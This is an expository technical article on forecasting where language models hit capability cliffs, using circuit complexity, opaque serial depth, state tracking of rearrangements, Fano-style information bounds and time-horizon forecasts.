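# Predicting where AI models fail from the formal structure of a task

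## What is being predicted, and from which properties of a task

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text one fragment at a time. They answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Their failures do not follow the order of difficulty that a person would expect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "complete accuracy collapse" that a team at Apple reported on puzzles with the gold medals that models of the same type won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

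The research described here tries to predict where a particular model will stop being reliable on a task, using a description of the task instead of the usual method of running the model on many examples. "Where" means a point on a scale of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a calculation or of events in a log. On some tasks, the success rate falls from near 100% to near zero over a narrow stretch of that scale, called a *capability cliff*. Researchers try to locate this cliff with *structural measures*, which are numbers or classes that they compute from the task itself before anyone runs a model on it.

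### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, 32 in some small models and 80 in some larger ones. Inside a layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. This design is called the transformer. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it produces one new token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the stack again.

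A model's stack of layers does not grow when the question gets harder, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent operations in sequence. To measure this limit, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define *opaque serial depth* as the longest sequence of computation that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. If a task needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results as text, called the *chain of thought*, and read them back in later passes.

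A forecaster can know this depth very early. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of it that depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so a developer can determine it before training begins. Across models with published weights, this version mostly follows the number of layers.

Deployed models usually run inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries or calls to other models. A model that can run code may use it for the part of a task that its layers handle badly, so any prediction about a model applies to that model in a particular setup.

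### Four measures and one task

*State tracking* means keeping a record correct while a sequence of operations changes it. In a small case, a text lists m successive rearrangements of five objects in a row, then asks where one of the objects is now. Theorists favour state tracking because many other tasks contain it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of evaluating program code and following entities through a long story, and proves that tracking a chessboard from a list of moves is at least as hard as the five-object task.

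A rearrangement of five objects can be written as five digits. In an example from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others where they are. If 12534 is applied next, it moves whatever is in fourth place to third, so the object that began first ends up third. Working through all five objects gives 32514, a single rearrangement with the same effect as the two in succession.

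*Output entropy* is the uncertainty about the correct output, in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The object can be in five places, so the entropy is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, reached only when all five are equally likely. After one random swap of two objects, the chosen object is still in its original place with probability 0.6, and the entropy is 1.8 bits.

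The entropy of the model's own next-token probabilities differs from the entropy of the task, because a model can assign nearly all its probability to a wrong place. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the two quantities separate symbols and defines the task's entropy as the entropy of the correct answer given the question and its context. Taken literally, that definition makes the task's entropy zero here, since the list of rearrangements determines the answer. The 2.3 bits measure the uncertainty of someone who knows the question but has not yet read the list.

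*State size* is the number of bits a reader must remember partway through a task to finish it correctly. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a reader who does not yet know which object the question will name must remember log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. This figure does not grow with the number of rearrangements, but it falls to about 2.3 bits if the question comes first, because the reader can then follow one object and ignore the rest. In other tasks, the state grows with the length of the input. To decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, a reader must keep a count, which takes about log₂ n bits.

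*Compositional depth is* the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Applying m rearrangements one at a time takes m steps. But grouping does not change the result as long as the order stays the same, so one can also merge neighboring pairs simultaneously, then merge the results in pairs, and repeat until one rearrangement is left. Each round halves the list, so a thousand rearrangements take ten rounds instead of a thousand steps. Depth therefore depends on the method used to do the task, and anyone who bases a forecast on depth has to state which method they assume.

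*Circuit complexity* does not depend on a choice of method, because it is the size and depth of the smallest circuit of simple gates that solves the problem for inputs of a given length. Size matters as well as depth because a shallow but enormous circuit could contain a table of every answer. A small fixed circuit can merge two rearrangements of five objects by looking up the result in a table of 120 rows and 120 columns, so the method of pairs becomes a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to log₂ m. Problems with circuits of this kind form the class NC¹, and Merrill and colleagues rely on an older theorem that this task is among the hardest in that class. Most theorists expect that circuits of constant depth cannot solve it.

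| Measure | 8 rearrangements | 1,000 rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, one object's place | at most 2.3 bits | at most 2.3 bits |
| State size, question at the end | 6.9 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Compositional depth, one at a time | 8 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Compositional depth, in pairs | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
| Circuit class | NC¹ (covers every length at once) | NC¹ (covers every length at once) |

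Only depth changes as the task gets harder, so a forecaster who looked at output entropy alone would expect the same accuracy at 8 and at 1,000. Shrinking the answer does not lower the task's circuit complexity either. In their chess proof, Merrill and colleagues use a version in which the answer is only whether the first object has returned to its place. That answer carries at most one bit, but the task stays in the same complexity class.

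Program length is another candidate. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The idea descends from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no algorithm can compute either one. Any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound on the complexity, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. The target score also matters, since 90% accuracy may take a much shorter program than 100%. The measure is of little help for the five objects, because a few lines of code work for every m.

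### A class, a size and a deployed model

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish between a theorem about a class of tasks, a limit at one input size, and the error rate of a product.

Circuit classes are defined for inputs of unbounded length. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a task in this sense is a family of problems, one for each size n. A hardness theorem states that no single transformer of fixed size can solve every problem in the family. It implies nothing about any single n, because a large enough model could memorise all the answers at that size.

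In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how much depth a transformer needs at a given input length for tasks with a fixed, finite set of states, which include the five objects. The depth that their construction needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length. By their figures, 32 layers suffice for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, all without a chain of thought. A fixed-depth transformer can therefore handle lengths that cover most practical uses, even though it fails in theory as inputs grow without bound. These results concern *expressivity*, meaning that some setting of the weights solves the task. They leave open whether training finds that setting, which is a question of *learnability*.

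A deployed model's error rate can be far from what either kind of theorem suggests, as the five-object task shows. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, sequences of just two rearrangements. Without visible reasoning, it answered 3 of 100 correctly, and in most of its errors it copied the latest rearrangement as though it were the new state. When it wrote intermediate steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly. Combining two rearrangements takes a single merge, which no depth bound rules out. Lee therefore warns that the asymptotic theorem does not establish why models err on finite inputs.

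Lee also tested ten models on a version with five people swapping rooms. The models could reason in text but not run code. With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five test documents, two models solved four, one solved one, and four solved none. The task's entropy, state size, depth and circuit class were the same for all ten. One of the four that solved none, Nemotron-3-Ultra, hit its output limit of 32,768 tokens on every document, so its failure was due to the setup as much as to the task. When Lee asked models only to list the swaps and merged them with ordinary code, all seven models that took the test both ways solved every document, including the four that had scored zero.

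A prediction therefore compares a structural measure of the task with some property of the model and its setup, such as the number of layers, the permitted length of reasoning, or access to code.

### Forecasts and the success rate they name

A *forecast* here is a prediction, made before the result is known, that specifies the model, the setup and the success rate. For example, "With up to 30,000 tokens of reasoning and no code, model X will place all five objects correctly in at least 99% of lists of 200 swaps, and in fewer than 10% of lists of 2,000." An explanation fitted afterwards can be much weaker evidence even if it uses the same measures, because whoever fits it can choose the measure that matches the result.

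*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal argument problems, explains model success after the fact. Its analysis used the results of 20 model configurations to relate success to properties such as the depth of the derivation. Once those properties were accounted for, the benchmark's own difficulty level had no detectable link to success in 11 of 12 tasks. This finding applies to the problems and models tested, and does not show how well the fitted relation would predict a new model's success.

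Researchers' forecasts tend to be less accurate than they expect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies how internal signals steer a model towards simple word tasks. Before running anything, the researchers committed to a predicted range of scores for each of 12 tasks. All 12 average scores were above the predicted range, and the researchers marked six of the predictions as falsified. For forming the past tense, they predicted a score between 0.35 and 0.55 and observed 0.91.

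Forecasts from trends have erred in the same direction. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the best model's *time horizon* at the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time skilled people need. For a 50% success rate, Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The uncertainty around the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it could be compared with the forecast because Cotra had specified a quantity and a success rate.

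The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model has the same small chance of error at every step and never recovers from an error. If its accuracy is 50% at 100 rearrangements, it is 99% at one and already below 99% at two. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, derived the general rule for a constant failure rate: the p horizon, the length at which the model succeeds with probability p, is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine in the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. Accuracy falls far too gradually to be a cliff, since the length must grow some 460-fold to take it from 99% to 1%.

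Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts, which is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reported that the 80% horizons of models at the time were a fourth to a sixth of their 50% horizons. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since given up the constant rate. Zhao argues that a single curve of success against task length can fit failure rates that rise, fall or stay level during a task, so extrapolating from 50% to 99% requires a further assumption about how the rate changes.

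A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time does not distinguish the tasks it always solved from the ones it never did, but a structural measure might.

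Confirming a high success rate also takes many trials. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. In Lee's calculation, claiming 99% reliability with 95% confidence requires 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. By the same arithmetic, the best models' score of five out of five on the 1,000-swap documents shows only that their success rate is above about 55%.

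## Proofs about what a model can compute before it writes anything

Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, before it writes any text. Most of these proofs compare the model with a circuit of simple gates. Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n. They ask how the circuits' size and depth (the length of the longest path from an input to the output) grow with n.

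### Three classes of circuits

AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at constant depth. Each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length N. For example, a circuit can check whether a string of zeros and ones contains two ones in a row by using one AND gate for each neighbouring pair and a single OR gate to combine the results, so the depth is two at every length. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, lies outside AC⁰ because the number of gates it needs at any constant depth grows faster than any polynomial. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, cites the classic bound that a circuit of depth h needs 2 to the power Ω(N^(1/(h−1))) gates to compute the parity of N bits, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

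TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A single gate can now decide whether most of the bits are ones. Parity also becomes easy to compute. A string has exactly k ones if it meets the threshold for k but not for k + 1, and a circuit can test every odd k at the same time.

In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. Composing rearrangements of five objects is in NC¹ because the rearrangements can be merged in pairs.

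Each class contains the one before it. TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰ because parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, and current methods are far from settling this. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), theorists lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

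In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that every number inside it has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. A number of this size can point to any position in the input, but it can't store the whole input.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. Most parts work on a few short numbers at a time. Any function of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit with a depth of three and a polynomial number of gates can contain its complete table of answers.

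Only one operation takes in more numbers as the text gets longer. At each position, an attention head scores all n positions, adds up the scores, divides each score by the total, and adds up the n weighted values. Threshold circuits can add n short numbers in a constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as d⊕. (The sum is approximate, as it is on real hardware.)

A layer therefore consists of a table for the scores, a sum, a table for dividing and weighting, another sum, and a table that combines the heads. Its depth is 3 + d⊕ + 3 + d⊕ + 3, or 9 + 2d⊕. Turning tokens into numbers at the start adds 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For 32 layers, that is 291 + 64d⊕. The formula does not include the input length, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

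The TC⁰ limit depends on the precision assumed. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the limit drops to AC⁰, a result that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, credits to Li and colleagues. Earlier authors showed that transformers with unlimited precision can carry out any computation. TC⁰ is only an upper limit, and Altabaa and colleagues point out that transformers with fixed precision cannot solve some problems inside it.

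The argument depends almost entirely on a transformer processing all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggested that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later proved this for S4 and Mamba, two state-space models, which pass a running summary from token to token. The argument does not cover a model that reads back its own output, so written reasoning needs separate proofs.

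### Why five objects are harder than four

In 1989 David Barrington proved that composing rearrangements of five objects is *NC¹-complete*. This means any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of such rearrangements, so if constant-depth circuits could compose the list, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

The proof builds logic gates from rearrangements, using the fact that their order matters. In the notation used earlier, each digit gives the new place of an object. Applying 23451, 31524, 51234 and 24153 in turn gives 35214 rather than the original order, even though the third undoes the first and the fourth undoes the second. Suppose the first and third are included only if a statement x is true, and the second and fourth only if y is true. If either statement is false, any remaining rearrangements cancel out and the objects end up in their original places. They end up out of order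 only when x and y are both true, so the list works as an AND gate.

Appending the rearrangement that undoes 35214 reverses the answer, which gives a NOT gate. Like 23451, 35214 moves all five objects round in a single cycle, so one gate's output can serve as the next gate's input once the places are renumbered. Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth k log₂ n becomes a list of roughly n^(2k) rearrangements, which is polynomial in n.

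With four objects, this construction fails after three levels. Doing a, doing b, undoing a and undoing b always amounts to an even number of swaps, so only 12 of the 24 possible orders can result. Combining two even rearrangements in the same way either does nothing or swaps two pairs at once. The order in which these double swaps are applied doesn't matter, so combining two of them in the same way always returns the objects to their original order.

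Mathematicians call a set of operations *solvable* if its dependence on order runs out in this way. For a solvable set, a circuit can find the final arrangement by counting. For four objects, it counts the odd rearrangements modulo 2, uses the result to set up a count modulo 3, then does two more counts modulo 2. Threshold gates can do each stage in constant depth, so the four-object task lies within TC⁰. Barrington's theorem covers every finite group of operations that is not solvable. The smallest such group consists of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects.

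If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, every transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision must misplace an object on some five-object lists, at infinitely many list lengths, but no such theorem applies to four-object lists.

### A test of the contrast

Merrill and colleagues tested this contrast on small models that they trained from scratch. The models read a sequence of operations and had to give the running result after each one. The researchers used three sets of 60 operations, so each set had 3,600 possible pairs, all of which were included in the training data. The first set was the even rearrangements of five objects, which is NC¹-complete. The second combined the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that runs from 0 to 4, which is in TC⁰ even though order still matters. The third was addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. For each sequence length, the researchers looked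 for the smallest number of layers that reached over 90% accuracy.

On the five-object task, transformers and the two state-space models needed more layers as the lists grew, as the theory predicts. A recurrent network, an older design that updates its memory one token at a time, needed only one layer at every length. But the transformers and state-space models also needed more layers for longer lists on the four-object task, where circuit theory gives no reason for it. At the same depth, transformers and Mamba did at least as well with four objects as with five, but this was only a difference of degree.

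Merrill and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that transformers may be unable to express the four-object solution, since they can't necessarily compute everything in TC⁰. The other is that they can express it, but training may fail to find it. Either way, a forecaster who relied on the circuit class would have wrongly expected the four-object task to need no extra depth.

### Layers that grow with the length

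The limit disappears if depth can grow slowly with the length of the input. In their later work on depth, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can handle any task with a fixed, finite set of states, where n is the number of input symbols and the brackets mean rounding up. Their construction resembles the method of merging in pairs. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for 107 symbols, but this leaves out the rounding. With rounding, the formula gives 64 symbols for 32 layers.

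They also proved that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. Each round doubles the length of path the model has checked. For example, a path of up to eight steps exists between two points if some midpoint lies within four steps of both. So 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. But the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

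Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, found the same doubling in a model that searches a network step by step. A model with k layers, where k is at least three, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead.

Making a transformer wider helps much less than making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth can go beyond TC⁰ only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. They also trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on lists of even rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the length n of the longest list on which accuracy was at least 95%. The number of layers followed 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, with an r² of 0.93. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements to the longest list.

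The fitted line puts the limit of a 24-layer model at about 310 rearrangements, while the construction guarantees only 16. The formulas for constructions therefore give lengths that some transformer can certainly handle, but they don't predict the limit of a trained one.

If a widely held conjecture is true, even a model whose depth grows with log n cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits, in which each gate may depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

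### Bounds that need no conjecture

A few limits do not depend on any unproved assumption. Their proofs are based on counting how much information attention can carry from one part of the text to another. The bandwidth model in a later section uses the same approach.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition in a single transformer layer. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each possible mother, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The model must give the answer at the token "John". Peng and colleagues imagine that Faye holds the list of professions and Xavier must give the answer. In a single layer, attention scores the professions using only the token "John", before the model has computed who John's mother is. Faye's contribution therefore can't depend on who the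 mother is, and must work for every possible mother.

Each attention head adds up its weighted values and its weights, so Faye's part of the text reaches Xavier as only d numbers plus one total, each of p bits. With H heads, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. Describing an arbitrary list of n professions takes n log₂ n bits. If n log₂ n is greater than H(d + 1)p, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier will answer wrongly for at least one of them.

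The bound also implies that if the message is R bits too short, the layer answers at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of random questions wrong. For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 66,048 bits. It must make some errors once there are around 5,300 people, and with 10,000 people it must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

A small change in design can remove such limits. Ma and Sojoudi showed that a single layer must carry on the order of N² bits to choose the next step in a densely connected network of N points, while two layers can do the entire search with only about N log N bits each. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers a single attention layer with recurrent layers around it. For the composition of two functions, adding the recurrent layers lowers the proven minimum from the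 order of n log n to the order of √n. It is not known whether √n is enough.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for several layers. Their task chains L lookups, each needing the result of the one before, and the prompt gives the tables in reverse order of use. In the models behind today's chatbots, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. The table for the last lookup comes first in the prompt, so its tokens can never receive the intermediate result that shows which entry matters. Later tokens have to fetch the entries one lookup at a time. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers fail if the product Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), whereas a very small model with L + 1 layers succeeds.

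The proof depends on the reverse order. If tokens could draw on the whole text, about log L layers would be enough. Proving a comparable limit for such models would also settle long-standing open questions about threshold circuits.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the argument to models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. Even exponentially many linear layers cannot make up for one missing layer of full attention on this task. According to *Indexing* (2026), no one has yet proved a bound for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision.

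These results show that an additional layer can make an enormous difference, but they apply to inputs far longer than any real text. For two layers, the condition of Chen and colleagues requires n to be at least (Hdp)²⁵⁶, which is about 10¹²³³ tokens with the same 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Other limits rest on conjectures about time or memory. Peng and colleagues showed that a computer can work out a fixed-depth transformer's output with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, so such a transformer cannot solve any problem that needs more memory. Finding a chain of permitted steps from a start to a goal needs more if the classes L and NL differ. It is a standard conjecture that they do, which would mean that a computer with this little memory can solve more problems when it is allowed to guess.

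3-SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. The strong version is that no fixed percentage reduction in the exponent, relative to trying all 2ⁿ combinations, remains possible as the conditions get longer.

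In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), for conditions of any fixed length. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis.

Among results about transformers, the refutation mainly affected those on how fast a computer can calculate attention. The usual method compares every token with every other, so its time grows with the square of the text length N. Several papers had used the strong hypothesis to argue that no method could be much faster. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole models with short token vectors, arguing that L layers of H heads need about LHN² steps, so computing the heads together would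 save little time.

Their proof works under either of two assumptions, and one of them, the 3-OV hypothesis, has not been refuted. It states that, given n vectors of zeros and ones, finding three that never all have a 1 in the same position takes about n³ steps. A much faster search would have refuted the strong hypothesis, but the strong hypothesis can be false even if no such search exists. Chukhin notes that the new algorithms are not known to speed up the search. The quadratic bound on attention has therefore lost its best-known support, but nobody has disproved it.

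Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which still rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for 3-SAT. Many older bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. It does not support the quadratic bound on attention, because faster attention would imply only a modest speed-up for satisfiability, which the weaker hypothesis allows.

| Result | Unproved assumption | Effect of the refutation |
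|---|---|---|
| One layer fails at composing two large functions (Peng and colleagues) | None | None |
| L layers fail at L chained lookups (Chen and colleagues) | None | None |
| Fixed depth fails on lists of five-object rearrangements (Merrill and colleagues) | TC⁰ differs from NC¹ | None |
| Fixed depth fails to find a chain of steps to a goal (Peng and colleagues) | L differs from NL | None |
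| A transformer with short token vectors takes about LHN² steps to compute (Saha and colleagues) | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis or 3-OV | Rests on 3-OV alone |

The last result concerns the time needed to calculate a given transformer's output, whether that output is right or wrong, so even with full support it would not have shown which tasks a model fails. A faster exact method would produce the same answers, including the same mistakes. Running time affects accuracy only when a developer replaces attention with a different, faster operation. Saha and colleagues cite a proof that no such replacement can capture every relationship between pairs of tokens if it runs in less than quadratic time.

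The refutation also did not make 3-SAT feasible in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that it is infeasible, assuming only that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time, so they do not cast doubt on that assumption.

### Why the theorems give no failure length

A theorem about all lengths does not imply anything about a particular length, and the proof for five objects contains no constants that would let us calculate where a particular transformer fails. In practice, "constant" depth may not be small. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and many models have more layers than that. The formula for merging in pairs gives 85 layers for a million symbols, only slightly more than the 80 in some existing models.

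The new satisfiability algorithms show how far a theorem can be from giving a usable number. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) works out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For problems with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every combination only when the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. The hypothesis is still false, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

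Precision raises a similar difficulty, because the TC⁰ proof lets the number of bits grow with the length of the text, while real models use a fixed number, such as 16. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results leave open whether practical transformers can solve hard problems when the input is short.

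## Limits from information: answer entropy, memory and communication

Circuit theorems do not give the length at which a model starts to fail, but a limit measured in bits might. If a task needs more bits than a model can carry, the model must sometimes fail, and the size of the shortfall should show how often. Researchers have applied this reasoning to the text a model writes, the memory it keeps while reading, and the information that attention moves from earlier tokens to later ones.

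### A ceiling from Fano's inequality

In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, Wan, Gao and colleagues study questions that need several linked facts from a long text, such as when the lead actor in a film directed by a certain author was born. They ask how accurate a model can be if it must answer in one call. "Single-pass" means one such call, in which the model may write thousands of tokens, not a single forward pass.

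Let A be the correct answer and Y everything the model writes. The *information demand* β is the entropy of A given the question and the context, and the *output capacity* C is the entropy of Y. Reading Y can reduce the uncertainty about A by at most C bits, so at least β − C bits remain.

Fano's inequality limits the same remainder from above. Suppose someone has read Y and still needs to learn the correct answer. A helper can first tell them whether the model's answer is right. If the model errs with probability P, this takes on average at most h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) bits. Only when the model is wrong must the helper add which of the other N − 1 possible answers is right, at a cost of at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Therefore

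β − C ≤ h(P) + P log₂(N − 1).

The term h(P) never exceeds 1. If all N answers are equally likely, β equals log₂ N, so the right-hand side is at most 1 + Pβ. Rearranging gives

accuracy = 1 − P ≤ (C + 1)/β.

With a capacity of 200 bits and a demand of 400, accuracy is at most 201/400, or about 50%. The ceiling stays at 100% until the demand reaches 201 bits, then falls. Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", but the ceiling falls much more gradually than in a capability cliff. It reaches 10% at a demand of 2,010 bits and 1% at 20,100 bits.

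### The test on Qwen3

Wan and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 7,200 questions about fictitious people and companies. Each question needed one to four linked facts, scattered out of order among many similar but irrelevant statements in a context of 500 to 10,000 tokens. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. They also built InfoQA, a program that splits a question into single lookups and calls the model separately for each one. The scores below are for the 14B model.

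| Linked facts | Context length | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The smaller model showed the same pattern. Over all questions with two to four linked facts, it averaged 0.17 with direct answers, 0.65 with a chain of thought and 0.74 with separate calls, compared with 0.32, 0.73 and 0.86 for the larger model.

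The theorem does not explain these steep declines. As with the list of rearrangements, the question and context together determine the answer, so its conditional entropy is zero, and a demand of zero can never exceed the capacity. Wan and colleagues justify treating the answers as equally likely by pointing to the many distractors of the right type, such as other names or dates. But these distractors are plausible only to a reader who has not followed the links, and conditional entropy assumes that the links have been followed.

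The capacity C has a similar problem. In the full proof, it is the entropy of the output given the question and context, which measures only the randomness in how the model samples its words. A model that answers every question correctly, with the same words each time, therefore has a capacity of zero.

To produce the curve they compare with the data, Wan and colleagues also assume that the demand is β₀ + αLγ^(k−1), where L is the context length and k the number of linked facts. They chose this formula because they assume that irrelevant text adds to the load and each further link multiplies it, and did not derive it from the entropy of the answer. For each way of prompting, they fit β₀, α, γ and C to the 24 average scores.

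The curve fits well, and with a chain of thought, the 14B model's scores differ from it by 0.032 on average. But the curve depends only on the ratio of C + 1 to the demand, so doubling β₀, α and C + 1 together leaves it unchanged, and the capacity in bits can't be determined from the data. For a prompt that asks the model to plan before solving, the fitted capacity is 36 bits for the 14B model and 178 bits for the smaller one, which makes little sense as a property of the models. The fitted curve is also not a true upper bound. For four linked facts in 4,000 tokens, it puts the limit for the 14B model with a chain of thought at 0.37, but the model scored 0.49.

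The curve may still be a useful summary of how accuracy depends on length and links, but it would need a test on lengths or models not used to fit it. The success of separate calls is weak evidence for a limit on output capacity, since other explanations also predict it. For example, small errors could accumulate over a long chain. Limits on depth would also make it difficult for a model that answers directly to do four dependent lookups in a few forward passes.

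### Information that a limited reader can use

One way to repair the argument is to measure uncertainty for a reader with limited abilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of an encrypted message. The message is almost useless to a real reader without the key, but in classical information theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

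Their definition starts with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible output y. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see the input. *Usable information* is the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), or how many bits the input saves a predictor from V. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information.

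In the five-object task, the list contains 2.3 bits of usable information about an object's place for a reader who can combine the rearrangements, and none for a reader who can only guess. Classical information theory gives 2.3 bits in both cases. Processing can create usable information, as decryption does, and writing down the intermediate arrangements can do the same for a language model.

This makes the demand greater than zero whenever a model cannot use the context. However, the demand now depends on the model as well as the task, so it is no longer a structural measure. To calculate it, a forecaster has to know how well the best predictor in V performs, which is close to what the forecaster is trying to predict.

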